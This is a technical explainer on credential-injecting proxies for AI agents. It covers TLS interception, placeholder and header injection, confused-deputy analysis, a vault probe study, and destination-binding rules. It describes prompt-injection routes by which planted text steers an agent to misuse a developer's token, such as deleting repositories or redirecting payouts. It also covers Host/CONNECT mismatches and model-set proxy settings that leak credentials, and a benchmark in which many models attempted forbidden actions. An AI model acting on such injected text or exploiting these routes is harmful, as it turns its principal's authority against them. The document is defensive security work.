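# Credential-Injecting Proxies for AI Agents: How They Leak Authority and How Binding Rules Limit It

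## What a credential-injecting proxy does

A credential-injecting proxy is a program that sits between an AI agent and the online services it calls, and adds a real key or token to the agent's requests. An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it run code and send requests. It usually runs inside a sandbox, a confined environment such as a container or a small virtual machine. With a proxy, the agent can ask GitHub for a list of issues without holding a GitHub token. The proxy adds the token, and GitHub responds as it would to any logged-in user. Companies build these proxies so that agents can use services that require a login without being given the credentials.

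### Why the agent should not hold the key

The reluctance comes from how a language model takes in text. Its instructions, the files it opens and the results its tools return all go into a single body of text, its context, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell its owner's text from a stranger's. Somebody who plants instructions in a web page or a file can therefore steer the agent. This attack is called prompt injection. *Securely deploying AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for operators, gives the example of a README file with unusual instructions, which the company's coding agent, Claude Code, might incorporate into its actions in ways the operator did not anticipate. Anthropic designs its models to resist prompt injection, but the guide still advises operators to add controls that hold when that resistance fails.

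Most of these keys are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds them. The provider (the service that issued the credential and accepts it) checks only the string, so a copy works as well as the original. The usual places to store a key are therefore poor choices when an agent is involved.

Developers commonly put keys in files or in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to the programs it starts. In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, Brandon Tuttle (2026) of the hosting company Vercel calls a key kept in either place a "transferable bearer credential". Tuttle explains that every program in the sandbox can read the key, and that malicious code can copy it to an outside server and use it long after the sandbox has stopped. Developers can also expose files by accident. Anthropic warns that read-only access to a code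 directory is enough to expose files that often hold secrets, such as `.env`, `~/.git-credentials`, `~/.aws/credentials` and `.npmrc`. Docker Sandboxes, which runs each agent in its own small virtual machine, has a mode that protects the user's repository from modification by giving the agent a private clone. Docker's *Isolation layers* cautions that the agent can still read a `.env` file in the original directory, even if Git is configured to ignore it.

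A key pasted into the prompt becomes part of the agent's context, and it can spread from there without an attacker. Infisical, a company that sells secrets management, says in *Agent Proxy* that anything in the context can end up in the model provider's logs and transcripts, or even in training data. It says keys also end up in shell history, log files and error reports as the agent works.

An operator can reduce this problem without a proxy by making tokens expire quickly, or by giving the agent an identity token that it exchanges for a very short-lived access token. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes the first option as tedious to manage and the second as hard to adopt, since many services do not accept identity tokens and the operator would have to build the exchange.

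### An agent with a stronger token than it needs

Suppose an agent only needs to read issues and post comments in one GitHub repository, `example-org/docs`. The token that authenticates its requests belongs to a developer in the organisation, so it can also push code, read private repositories and change settings wherever that developer can. This kind of mismatch is common. For example, to connect GitHub, Docker's *Manage credentials* has the user run `gh auth token` on the host (the user's own machine), which prints the token of the user's existing GitHub login.

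When the agent comments on issue 42, its software sends an HTTP request roughly like this one:

```
POST /repos/example-org/docs/issues/42/comments HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer <credential>
Content-Type: application/json

{"body": "The broken link now works."}
```

The full address begins with a scheme, here `https`, which means the connection is encrypted, unlike plain `http`. The host, `api.github.com`, is the server's name, and a port number (443 by default for HTTPS) identifies the service on that server. `POST` is the method, or kind of action. It typically creates something, whereas `GET` reads. The path, which starts at `/repos`, identifies what the request acts on, and a question mark and a query string of extra parameters can follow it. The headers are named lines of information about the request, including `Authorization`, where the GitHub credential goes.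 The body contains the content, here the comment.

To read the list of issues, the agent sends a `GET` to the same host with the shorter path `/repos/example-org/docs/issues` and no body. A request to delete the whole repository would also go to `api.github.com` with the same `Authorization` header, and would differ only in its method and path. A proxy that checks only the host cannot distinguish these requests, so it can become a confused deputy, a program that a caller induces to use authority the caller does not have.

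### The path of one request

Most command-line tools read the `HTTPS_PROXY` environment variable and send their traffic to the address it contains. For an encrypted request, the tool first sends the proxy a `CONNECT` message with the destination host's name. An ordinary proxy then opens a tunnel and passes encrypted bytes in both directions. It can refuse the connection, but it cannot read or change what goes through, so it cannot add a credential.

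To read and change an HTTPS request, a credential-injecting proxy has to end the encrypted connection itself. In TLS, the protocol that secures HTTPS, the server presents a certificate, which is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular hostname. The client accepts the certificate if the signature traces back to a certificate authority it trusts. The proxy's operator therefore configures the sandbox to trust an additional authority, which the proxy controls. When the agent's software connects to `api.github.com`, the proxy issues a certificate for that name, signs it with its own authority and completes the TLS handshake in GitHub's place. The proxy can then decrypt the request. Engineers call this TLS interception or TLS termination, and it would be a man-in-the-middle attack if done without the consent of the person whose connection is intercepted.

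Anyone who holds that certificate authority's private key can impersonate any website to the sandbox. Vendors limit this risk in different ways. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* describes giving each sandbox its own short-lived authority and keeping the private key in a helper process of the container runtime. Vercel also creates an authority for each sandbox and discards it when the sandbox stops. Infisical's *Standalone Agent Proxy* describes a three-level chain for a proxy shared by a whole team. The root key never leaves Infisical's server and signs a seven-day intermediate certificate for the proxy. The proxy uses that intermediate to issue a 24-hour certificate for each hostname.

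Tools in the sandbox need different setup to trust the new certificate authority. Programs such as curl, Python and Node.js find it through environment variables. GitHub's `gh` tool uses the operating system's list of trusted certificates instead, so on a Mac Infisical adds its local root certificate to the user's keychain, which prompts the user for a password once.

Once the proxy can read a request, it compares it with the operator's rules. Each rule names at least a host. Docker's built-in `github` service covers six domains, including `api.github.com`, `github.com` and `raw.githubusercontent.com`. *Credential proxy*, the documentation for fnox, a command-line tool for managing secrets, gives a narrower rule that attaches a GitHub token only to `GET`, `POST` and `PATCH` requests to `api.github.com`, and only under the paths of one owner's repositories. Products differ in how they handle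 requests that match no rule. By default, fnox refuses requests to any host without a rule, while Infisical's shared proxy forwards them unchanged and without a credential. Infisical reasons that much of what an agent does, such as reading documentation or installing packages, needs no credential.

Next, the proxy fetches the real credential from a store the sandbox cannot reach. Docker uses the host operating system's keychain, or a command such as `gh auth token` that the host runs when needed, and keeps the command's output for 55 minutes by default. The proxy writes the token into the `Authorization` header and opens a second TLS connection to the real `api.github.com`, whose certificate it verifies. GitHub treats the request as an ordinary call from the token's owner and creates the comment. The proxy then encrypts GitHub's response again and returns it to the sandbox. Docker's *Architecture*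 describes the same route in six steps, in which the proxy checks the network policy before it retrieves any credential.

A proxy doesn't always need to intercept encrypted traffic to add credentials. Claude Code can send its requests for Anthropic's own models in plain text to a local proxy, which can add the key and forward them over HTTPS. An operator can also give the agent a custom tool in place of network access. In Anthropic's example, the agent passes git commands to a server, and a git proxy on the host adds the authentication before contacting the remote repository. This avoids the certificates that interception requires, but somebody has to write or install a tool for each service, whereas an intercepting proxy works with any service that uses HTTP. Vercel's firewall decrypts only the traffic to domains whose policies need to inspect or change the request. For other domains, it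 reads the hostname from the unencrypted start of the handshake and lets allowed connections through.

### Header injection and placeholder replacement

Proxies attach the credential in one of two ways. In header injection, the proxy adds the authentication header to every request that matches a rule, overwriting any value the agent put there. Docker's services and Cloudflare's outbound Workers (small programs that handle a sandbox's outgoing requests) both do this. In Cloudflare's example, a few lines of JavaScript set a secret header on any request to `github.com`. The agent doesn't need to send a credential. Docker places a dummy value, `proxy-managed`, inside the sandbox, mainly for programs that won't start without a key, and the proxy injects the real key regardless of the dummy value.

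In placeholder replacement, the agent uses a worthless string as its key, and the proxy swaps in the real credential when it finds that string in an outgoing request. For custom secrets, Docker generates a random placeholder and ties it to chosen hosts and headers. If the placeholder appears in any other header, the proxy forwards it unchanged. Infisical's *proxied services* feature supports both header rewriting and placeholder replacement. Infisical recommends replacement when a client requires a plausible-looking key or a provider expects the credential outside the headers. The messaging service Telegram, for example, expects it in the URL path. fnox lets the operator choose a placeholder that begins with `ghp_`, like a GitHub token, for software that checks the format.

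| Mechanism | What the agent holds | What the proxy does |
|---|---|---|
| Docker services | A fixed dummy value | Overwrites the authentication header on requests to the service's domains |
| Docker custom secrets | A random placeholder | Replaces it in chosen headers, for chosen hosts |
| Cloudflare outbound Workers | Nothing | Sets whatever header the operator's code specifies for a host |
| Infisical header rewrite | Nothing | Adds or replaces a named header |
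| Infisical secret substitution | A placeholder | Replaces it in the parts of the request the operator lists |
| fnox | A placeholder | Replaces it in one header when domain, method and path also match |

Header injection adds a credential to a request even if the program that sent the request didn't intend to use one. With Docker's `github` service enabled, a script that fetches a public file from `raw.githubusercontent.com` sends the developer's token too, although the file doesn't require it. Under placeholder replacement, the same script would send no credential unless its author had included the placeholder. This helps prevent accidental use, but it is a weaker defence against an attacker, because any program in the sandbox can read the placeholder and include it deliberately. Header injection also discards any other credential the agent has picked up and tries to use with that service,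 while a proxy that only looks for its placeholder will normally let such a credential through.

By 2026, Docker, Cloudflare, Vercel, Infisical and fnox had all documented working versions of the technique, and Anthropic recommended it to operators who need to keep credentials away from an agent. The products were still changing. Docker labelled its custom secrets experimental, and Infisical (2026) announced general availability of its Agent Proxy on 30 July, then deprecated it in favour of *Agent Vault*, which it marked as a preview.

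### Outside the sandbox, and the only way out

Either design fails if the agent can get at the proxy's secrets. The proxy holds the real credentials in memory, along with a key that can sign certificates, and a program that can read that memory can take the credentials directly. Docker runs the agent inside a virtual machine and the proxy outside it, which matters because the agent can obtain administrator rights inside the machine. Infisical's shared proxy runs on a separate computer. fnox starts the proxy and the agent under the same user account, and its documentation acknowledges that the agent's process could read fnox's configuration or run `fnox get` to fetch the secret. For agents that the user does not trust, fnox recommends a container or virtual machine that has no access to the credential stores and can reach the network only through the proxy.

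The route to the network matters because an agent that bypasses the proxy could send the private files it has read to any server, and the proxy's rules and logs would not cover that traffic. Bypassing the proxy does not give the agent the token. Its request reaches GitHub with no credential or a useless placeholder, so GitHub will not accept a comment from it. Setting `HTTPS_PROXY` does not prevent a bypass, because programs can ignore it. Anthropic notes that the `fetch()` function in Node.js does so by default.

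So the network itself has to enforce the restriction. Anthropic describes a container with no network connection, only a socket that leads to a proxy on the host. Vercel redirects outgoing TCP connections and DNS queries (the lookups that turn hostnames into addresses) through a firewall outside the virtual machine. Infisical's version for personal computers blocks direct connections and DNS, so a tool that tries to bypass the proxy fails visibly. On Linux machines where it cannot set up a private network for the agent, it issues a warning and falls back to shared networking, and the restriction again depends on whether each tool uses the proxy variables.

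Besides the token, an AI agent may be able to use the developer's SSH keys. Many developers run an SSH agent, a background program that holds their private keys and signs data on request. Docker Sandboxes forwards access to it by default, although sandbox definitions in the newest format must enable it explicitly. The private key stays on the host, as the GitHub token does, but a process in the sandbox can still request a signature and, if the network policy allows an SSH connection to GitHub, push code in the developer's name. Infisical removes the SSH agent's address from the AI agent's environment, because a process that can reach the SSH agent can authenticate as the user without reading a key file.

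## Why hiding a secret does not limit its use

A credential-injecting proxy prevents an AI agent from reading a token, much as an SSH agent protects a private key. Keeping the token secret does not limit what the AI agent can do with it. For example, if the proxy checks only the host, an AI agent that cannot read a developer's GitHub token can still use it to delete any repository that the developer can delete.

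*Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of security in multi-agent systems, lists token theft and confused-deputy attacks as separate threats. In token theft, the attacker copies a bearer credential out of an agent or a tool and replays it from somewhere else. In a confused-deputy attack, planted text induces an agent to use its legitimate authority for the attacker's goal. This attack involves no copying, so it works just as well with a credential that nothing in the sandbox can read.

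*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents that a healthcare technology company ran in production. Maiti found 12 API keys in one agent's `.bashrc` file, including a GitHub token and credentials for Amazon's cloud. Another agent kept all its credentials in a file that any program on the machine could read. Maiti removes the keys from these places by running a credential proxy in a separate container beside each agent. An attacker who takes over an agent then gets "access to the proxy interface, not the raw credentials". The attacker can still use the credentials through that interface, because the proxy authenticates requests that stay within its limits on rate, destination and payload size.

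### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy described it about eleven years later in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), calling the story "nearly true" because he had changed some inessential details.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users started it by typing `RUN (SYSX)FORT` and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Hardy and his colleagues had also changed the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to `(SYSX)STAT`, a file name hard-coded in the compiler. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write files in its own directory.

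The same directory contained the billing information, in a file named `(SYSX)BILL`. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The compiler tried to open the file for writing, and the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a home files licence. The compiler then wrote the debugging output over the billing information.

Hardy finds a problem with each obvious fix. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and users with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse to write to `(SYSX)BILL` specifically, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and the compiler would need changing for each new one. The code that wrote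 the debugging output was correct until Hardy and his colleagues granted the licence. To notice the problem, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler running with authority from two sources. It had the permissions of the user who started it, which it needed for the debugging output, and a licence to write in SYSX, which it needed for the statistics. A request to open a file contained only the file's name, so the compiler could not specify which authority to use. As a result, the licence allowed a request that should have depended on the user's permissions.

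Tymshare then added a system call that let a program "switch hats" by choosing one of its two authorities before it opened a file. With the user's authority selected, a request to open `(SYSX)BILL` would fail. This solved the original problem, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had permissions other than file access. The rules for opening a file were also growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they took fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

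### The proxy in the compiler's place

The roles in Hardy's story closely match those in the GitHub example, where an agent only needs to read issues and post comments in `example-org/docs`.

| Role | At Tymshare | With a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The proxy |
| Authority of its own | The home files licence | The developer's GitHub token |
| Intended use | Writing statistics to `(SYSX)STAT` | Reading issues and posting comments in one repository |
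| Person who chooses the target | The user who runs the compiler | Whoever planted text in the agent's context |
| Target | `(SYSX)BILL` | The path of a repository to delete |
| Check that fails to stop it | The compiler has a licence for SYSX | The host is `api.github.com` and the token permits deletion |

The user at Tymshare gave the file name to the compiler directly, while a stranger can reach the proxy only through the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists further differences from Hardy's case. A language model's decision depends on its prompt and varies from run to run, and the chain of authority passes through people, operators, software and other agents. The hostile request arrives as content inside an email, a document or a tool's response, whereas at Tymshare it was an explicit instruction to a program.

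The argument that a proxy can lend out its authority has three premises:

1. The proxy holds authority that the author of some untrusted text lacks.
2. Untrusted text can influence the requests that the agent sends.
3. The proxy attaches the credential because of where a request came from or what it resembles, for example because it came from the right sandbox and is going to GitHub.

It follows that whoever steers the agent can borrow the authority, up to the limits of the proxy's rules and of the credential itself.

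The first premise is true of any proxy worth attacking. How far the second holds depends on the model. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, summarises a test of 27 models in which planted text presented a forbidden action as a step in the user's task. The 15 flagship models attempted the action in 19% of trials on average, and the 12 cheaper models, which suit high-volume work, in 60%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never attempted it and GPT-4o mini always did. These rates count attempts in a sandbox, where no real damage was done. A resistant model reduces the risk, but an attacker who keeps trying may still succeed against a model that scored zero on one benchmark.

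The third premise is the one a proxy's designer can change. Mellafe Zuvic's audit of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit found the same weakness in the layer above the proxy, where agent software turns a model's output into tool calls. All three limit which tools or actions the model can use, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy before executing it. A demonstration with a mock payment system used a fixed output in place of a compromised model. The output contained a request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain's normal code path carried it out.

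Mellafe Zuvic then put a check called ScopeGate in front of the tool. It refused the same call because the account was not on a list of verified accounts. The operator writes that list, and neither the model nor anything in its context can alter it, so planted text can change the account in the request but not the accounts the check accepts. ScopeGate also stopped all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that was given ScopeGate's reasons for refusal and tried again. ScopeGate's own author ran these tests, on a small number of tools.

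*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) explains why it is not enough for a proxy to establish more firmly where a request came from. It describes a system in which programs attach a cryptographic tag to the records they pass to an agent, so that the agent's software can reject forged ones. If a legitimate program reads an attacker's text and tags it, the tag is valid and the software accepts the record. The tag proves which program handled the text but is no evidence that the text's author had any right to give orders. Similarly, a proxy that has securely identified the sandbox still can't tell whose instruction the agent was following.

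### When the agent had permission anyway

An operator might reply that this is not a confused deputy problem, because the developer connected the agent to GitHub, the token permits deletion, and the proxy did what its rules allowed.

On one reading of the definition, the operator is right. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) formalizes the definition with a user *U*, a deputy *D* and a privilege (*o*, *r*), which is a right *r* over an object *o*. Priv(*U*) is the set of privileges *U* has. A confused deputy occurs when the privilege is not in Priv(*U*) but is in Priv(*D*), and *D* exercises it because of a request from *U*. If *U* is the agent, and the operator has allowed the agent everything the token permits, then the privilege to delete the repository is in Priv(*U*), so there is no confused deputy.

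The answer changes if *U* is the person who wrote the planted text, because that person has no rights in the repository. If we treat the agent and the proxy together as the deputy, and the planted text as the request, all the conditions hold. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, use a test that leads to the same conclusion. Under part of their definition, there is no attack if the adversary could have made the change directly. A stranger who could already delete `example-org/docs` would have no reason to plant instructions for an agent.

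The operator's reply would also excuse the compiler, which had permission to write to the billing file, `(SYSX)BILL`. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) points out that the compiler was supposed to have the access it used, but used it "for the wrong purpose". Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2023) distinguish permission, a direct right of access, from authority, the ability to cause effects, including through other programs. The user at Tymshare had no permission to write to the billing file but did have the authority, because the compiler would do it on request. Similarly, somebody who can get text into an agent's context has authority on GitHub without having permission there.

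Part of the objection still holds. *Silent Egress* (2026) observes that the problem in traditional cases is which party the deputy is serving, whereas with an agent it is what the principal (the person the agent works for) intended. An agent may work for the right developer throughout and still misjudge what that developer wants. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, conclude that one cannot judge an action by its content alone. In their example, an instruction to delete a file may be routine cleaning or sabotage, depending on who gave it and what task the user had set. To tell these apart, a defence would need information about which inputs led the model to act. Siu and colleagues treat this information as an ideal, since it would have to be inferred from the workings of a neural network, and a perfect method for doing that may not exist.

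A proxy has even less information for judging a request than the agent's own software does. A deletion that the developer asked for and one that a stranger planted can reach the proxy as byte-for-byte identical requests. Unless the proxy consults a person or receives trustworthy information about the task, it has to allow both or refuse both. The agent in the example never needs to delete a repository, so refusing both does not hinder the developer. The choice is harder for comments, because the agent needs to post them.

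### Naming the permission together with the object

Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies an object and gives its holder permission to use it. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog, quotes Hardy's summary of the idea: "don't separate designation from authority". In the capability version of his story, the compiler writes statistics using its own capability for the statistics file, and writes debugging output using a capability that the user passes to it for the output file. A user who may not write to the billing file has no capability for it, and can't get the compiler to write there just by knowing the file's name.

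Miller and colleagues contrast capabilities with ambient authority, which they define as authority that its user exercises without selecting it. They compare it to doors that have no keys and open by themselves for anyone allowed through. Ordinary Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file by name without presenting a particular permission, and whether the request succeeds depends on the account the program runs under.

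Header injection gives a sandbox ambient authority over a web service, because no program has to select the token. Miller and colleagues warn that when the name of a resource and the authority over it travel separately through a system, bringing them back together is likely to produce confused deputies. A credential-injecting proxy is designed to bring them together. It takes a URL from the agent, which may have gotten it from an attacker, and adds a token from the operator's store to the request.

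A proxy built on capabilities would give the agent a handle for "post a comment on an issue in `example-org/docs`". The handle would specify the repository and the operation, so the agent would supply only the issue number and the comment text. If planted text told the agent to delete the repository, the agent would have no handle for that operation. A custom tool that can do only one thing comes close to this.

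A placeholder shares some of these qualities, because a program has to select it by including it in a request. This matches the model Miller and colleagues call "capabilities as keys", in which a person chooses both a key and a door. In their comparison, keys protect against confused deputies better than lists of who may access what, and true object capabilities protect best.

The placeholder does not designate a resource or an action. It stands for a whole GitHub token, and the host, method and path in the rest of the request determine what the token will do, so the same placeholder works for reading an issue and for deleting a repository. A rule such as fnox's, which limits a placeholder to certain methods and paths, supplies some of the missing designation from outside the credential. Macaroons, which are tokens that holders can add restrictions to, put the limits in the credential itself.

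A placeholder is also ordinary text, which the agent can write into a file or a message. Most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so a program cannot pass one on by writing it down. In an object-capability system, a program can pass a capability only to something it already has a capability to reach. A placeholder's text can go anywhere, although it is useless without a connection to the proxy.

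Choosing a key is a safeguard only if the program chooses it for a specific purpose. Miller and colleagues warn that someone who tries every key on a ring to open a door risks becoming a confused deputy, even if each key is distinct. They suggest imagining a label on each key that records its purpose. A proxy that searches its store for any credential that fits the requested host does something similar to trying every key. Text planted in an agent's context can lead it to use the right placeholder for the wrong purpose, and the proxy detects only that the placeholder is present.

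Even proper capabilities do not prevent every confused-deputy attack. Rajani and colleagues prove this for a small programming language. They define a program as free of these attacks if, for every location the attacker wants to change, either nothing the attacker does can affect the final value or the attacker could have written that value there directly. In one of their examples, a trusted program copies a value from a place where the attacker can write to a place where the attacker cannot. The program already has the capability it needs, and the attacker controls only the value that gets copied. They compare this to SQL injection, in which an attacker's input reaches a protected database through a web server.

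The equivalent attack on the agent whose handle only posts comments is to influence the comment's text. A stranger may get the agent to post a misleading link, or a passage from a private file, under the developer's name, even though the handle cannot be used to delete anything. Rajani and colleagues find restrictions under which capabilities prevent every such attack, but say that these make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. They also examine an alternative, which is to label each value with the sources that influenced it and stop untrusted values from reaching protected places. Complete tracking prevents all confused-deputy attacks in their language, but slows programs down. It is difficult to apply to a language model because, as Siu and colleagues describe, nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a given output.

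### What secrecy does achieve

Secrecy still changes what an attacker can do, most clearly after the session. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) divides the exposure of a credential into five stages: someone puts it in a prompt or file, the system copies it into logs and memory, an injection or error triggers its misuse, the credential authorises harmful actions, and the attacker keeps using it outside the original agent and session. If the agent never receives the credential, the first two stages largely disappear, and the attacker has no credential to reuse elsewhere.

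The attacker therefore has to act through the proxy while the sandbox is running, and cannot replay the token later from another machine. Some effects still outlast the session. A deleted repository stays deleted, and a stranger the agent added as a collaborator can keep using that access from their own account.

A proxy also simplifies revocation. In an example from Miller and colleagues, Alice wants to give Bob access to Carol that she can later withdraw. She gives him access to a forwarder, which passes his messages to Carol, and keeps a control that can switch it off. Bob may share the forwarder with others, but everyone using it loses access when Alice switches it off. A proxy is such a forwarder, so the operator can remove a rule or replace a token in one place, without searching for copies in every sandbox, log and shell history.

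Because each authenticated request passes through the proxy, the operator can also log how credentials are used. Kenney and colleagues advise logging which connection the agent used and what the policy decided, with the credentials removed. Such a log can show that the agent deleted a repository at a certain time, but not who wanted it deleted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives an example in which a user asks for a summary of invoices and one of the emails contains a payment request. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment. Its records identify an authenticated caller but do not connect the payment to the email.

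Keeping all the credentials in one place means that a single breach can expose them all. Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, cites the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a gateway that companies use to send requests to many model providers. Attackers harvested model API keys, cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords, affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. Hartman blames the concentration of long-lived credentials in a single component, and proposes a broker that separates the part that approves requests from the part that issues credentials. The agent gets tokens that expire within seconds or minutes. In his example, an attacker who takes control after the agent has received a token to read monitoring data cannot move on to the database, because that credential does not exist yet. But the compromised agent can request it from the broker. The first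 token's short life does not prevent that request, so whether the attacker gets any further depends on the broker's policy.

### The Corvic study

Kenney and colleagues also tested secrecy in a working product from their employer, Corvic AI. Corvic's Security Vault stores each credential in a "connector" with the address of the service it belongs to. Code that an agent runs receives the connector's identifier. When that code calls the service, the vault adds the credential outside the sandbox. On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments in the product's Python sandbox, one with a connector for GitHub and one with a connector for FRED, an economic data service at `api.stlouisfed.org`.

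The expected result of each probe was written down before the probe ran. Some probes looked for the credential inside the sandbox. The 20 environment variables contained nothing that looked like a secret, and none of 12 common credential files existed. A GitHub request that the code had prepared but not sent had no `Authorization` header, which indicates that the vault adds it later. Two probes tried the internal addresses where Amazon's and Google's clouds can issue credentials to programs running on them, and both timed out after six seconds.

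The positive control was a request to GitHub for the details of the logged-in user. It succeeded although the code supplied no credential, so the vault must have added one. The negative controls included calls to three echo services, which send back whatever they receive, and their replies contained no credential. A call to OpenAI's API also returned a missing-authentication error, even with the GitHub connector attached. Both kinds of control are necessary because a sandbox with no network connection would also leak nothing. The reported total was 16 probes in seven areas, and all gave the expected result.

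The call to FRED failed because the connector was set up to put the key in the `Authorization` header, but FRED requires it in the query string, as a parameter called `api_key`. FRED returned an error saying that the key was not set. Kenney and colleagues describe this as a functional failure with a secure outcome, and they scored function separately from security, so it does not lower the total of 16. It does weaken the experiment as evidence, because without a successful call the experiment cannot show that the vault was attaching the credential to anything. Finding no credential at the echo services therefore means less. The GitHub experiment, with two echo services and one unrelated API, is the better test of whether the vault sends a credential only to the host it belongs to.

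None of the probes tested whether the vault would refuse a harmful request to the correct host. In the positive control, code with no credential of its own got a response as an authenticated GitHub user. Code that an attacker had induced the agent to run would get the same response.

Kenney and colleagues address this in a separate assessment of eight threats. They scored each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two scores, first without the vault and then with it.

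| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong host | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |
| Replay of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

The scores are Kenney and colleagues' own judgements and are useful only for ranking. The two highest remaining scores are for an over-privileged connector and for indirect prompt injection, which arrives in material the agent reads. The first stays high because a token with write permission keeps that permission when a vault holds the token, and only the provider's own permissions can narrow it. Kenney and colleagues write that these two threats "move least", but their scores don't support this. The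 connector's score drops by only 3 points, but the score for prompt injection drops by 13, from 25 to 12, which is more than the drop for token replay. The drop for prompt injection is also untested, because neither experiment exposed an agent to planted text. They recommend running an established injection benchmark against a system with a vault to measure the remaining risk.

The researchers tested their own company's product in their own account, and they acknowledge that 16 probes are too few to estimate how often anything fails. Their search for secrets relied on familiar patterns and could have missed a credential in an unusual format. They also did not test redirects, in which a server sends the client to another address, or DNS rebinding, in which a hostname begins to point to a different machine. Either could cause a credential meant for one host to reach another.

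## Binding a credential to its destination

In the Corvic study, the vault did not attach a GitHub credential to requests that openly named another host. A request can also name the right host and still arrive at the wrong server, because of a redirect, a changed DNS answer or a setting that reroutes the connection. A rule that binds a credential to its destination has to cover these cases too:

> The proxy attaches credential *C* to a request only if the connection it opens for that request uses TLS, the server proves its name with a certificate that the proxy verifies, and the scheme, host and port are on the list for *C*.

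Each credential has a set of permitted destinations, specified by scheme, host and port. The proxy's connection must go to one of these destinations, and the server's certificate must be valid for that host. For the agent that reads issues and posts comments, the only permitted destination is `api.github.com` over `https` on port 443.

The port matters because a different program may be listening on another port of the same machine. Each credential has its own list of allowed destinations, separate from the list of hosts the sandbox may contact. For example, an agent may need to download packages from a public registry that should not receive its GitHub token. Docker keeps the two lists separate in its kits, which are packages that set up a sandbox. A domain that receives a credential is listed in both the kit's network policy and the credential's injection rule.

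Of the products described so far, fnox comes closest to the full rule. It matches exact domain names, accepts only HTTPS on port 443 and verifies the real server's certificate before it replaces a placeholder. The rule controls only which server receives the credential, so a permitted server may still repeat the secret in its reply or host an attacker's account.

### The connection the proxy actually makes

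Planted text can influence which destination the agent requests, so the proxy has to check both the name in the request and the resulting connection.

A flaw in Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, could expose a credential even when the hostname check passed. AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) describes the toolkit's `http_request` tool, which let an operator bind a credential to a set of approved hostnames. (A CVE number identifies one publicly reported vulnerability.) The tool also had a `proxies` setting that the model could fill in. Planted text could lead the model to request an approved host through an attacker's proxy. The check passed because the URL named an approved host, and the tool attached the credential. The attacker's proxy received the request first and could read the credential in the `Authorization` header. OSV's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) lists 0.8.2 as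 the first fixed version.

AWS had reported a simpler flaw in the same toolkit two weeks earlier, in *CVE-2026-15746* (2026). A tool that stored an agent's memories in an Elasticsearch database let the model set both the database's address and the key. If the model left out the key, the tool used the operator's key and, as Debian's *CVE-2026-15746* records, sent it to whichever host the model had specified. Nothing tied the key to a particular server. The remedy for both flaws is to let only the operator control settings that affect where an authenticated connection goes.

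Many company networks legitimately send all outgoing traffic through their own proxy, so the credential-injecting proxy connects to the company's machine first. The rule still works because it applies to the server at the far end of the TLS session, and an ordinary company proxy passes GitHub's certificate through intact. If the company's proxy intercepts TLS, it presents its own certificate and can read the token. The credential-injecting proxy should then refuse to connect, unless the operator has deliberately configured it to trust the company's certificate authority.

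### Four places for a host name

A tool that sends requests through a proxy can write the host's name in four places.

| Place | What it normally determines |
|---|---|
| `CONNECT` line | Where the proxy should open an encrypted connection |
| Server name in the TLS handshake | Which certificate the server presents |
| `Host` header | Which of the sites on a server should handle the request |
| URL in the request line | Where the proxy should send a plain HTTP request |

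The `CONNECT` line and the `Host` header usually name the same server, but a program in the sandbox can make them differ. Suppose a proxy chooses the credential by the `Host` header and the server by the `CONNECT` line. A hostile program can put its author's server in the `CONNECT` line and `api.github.com` in the `Host` header, and the proxy will send the GitHub token to the author's server. Verifying the certificate against the name in the `CONNECT` line does not prevent this, because the author's server can have a valid certificate for its own name. A proxy that chooses the credential by the `CONNECT` line and the server by the `Host` header will also leak the token if the program swaps the two names.

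A mismatched `Host` header can cause harm even if the proxy uses the `CONNECT` line to choose both the credential and the server. Many websites share front-end servers, which use the `Host` header to decide which site should handle a request. If a permitted host is on a shared server and the proxy forwards the agent's `Host` header unchanged, the token may go to another customer's site.

An intercepting proxy performs one TLS handshake with the agent and another with the real server, and a server name appears in both. The proxy should use the name the agent sends only for the certificate it shows the agent. It should supply the name itself in the handshake with the real server.

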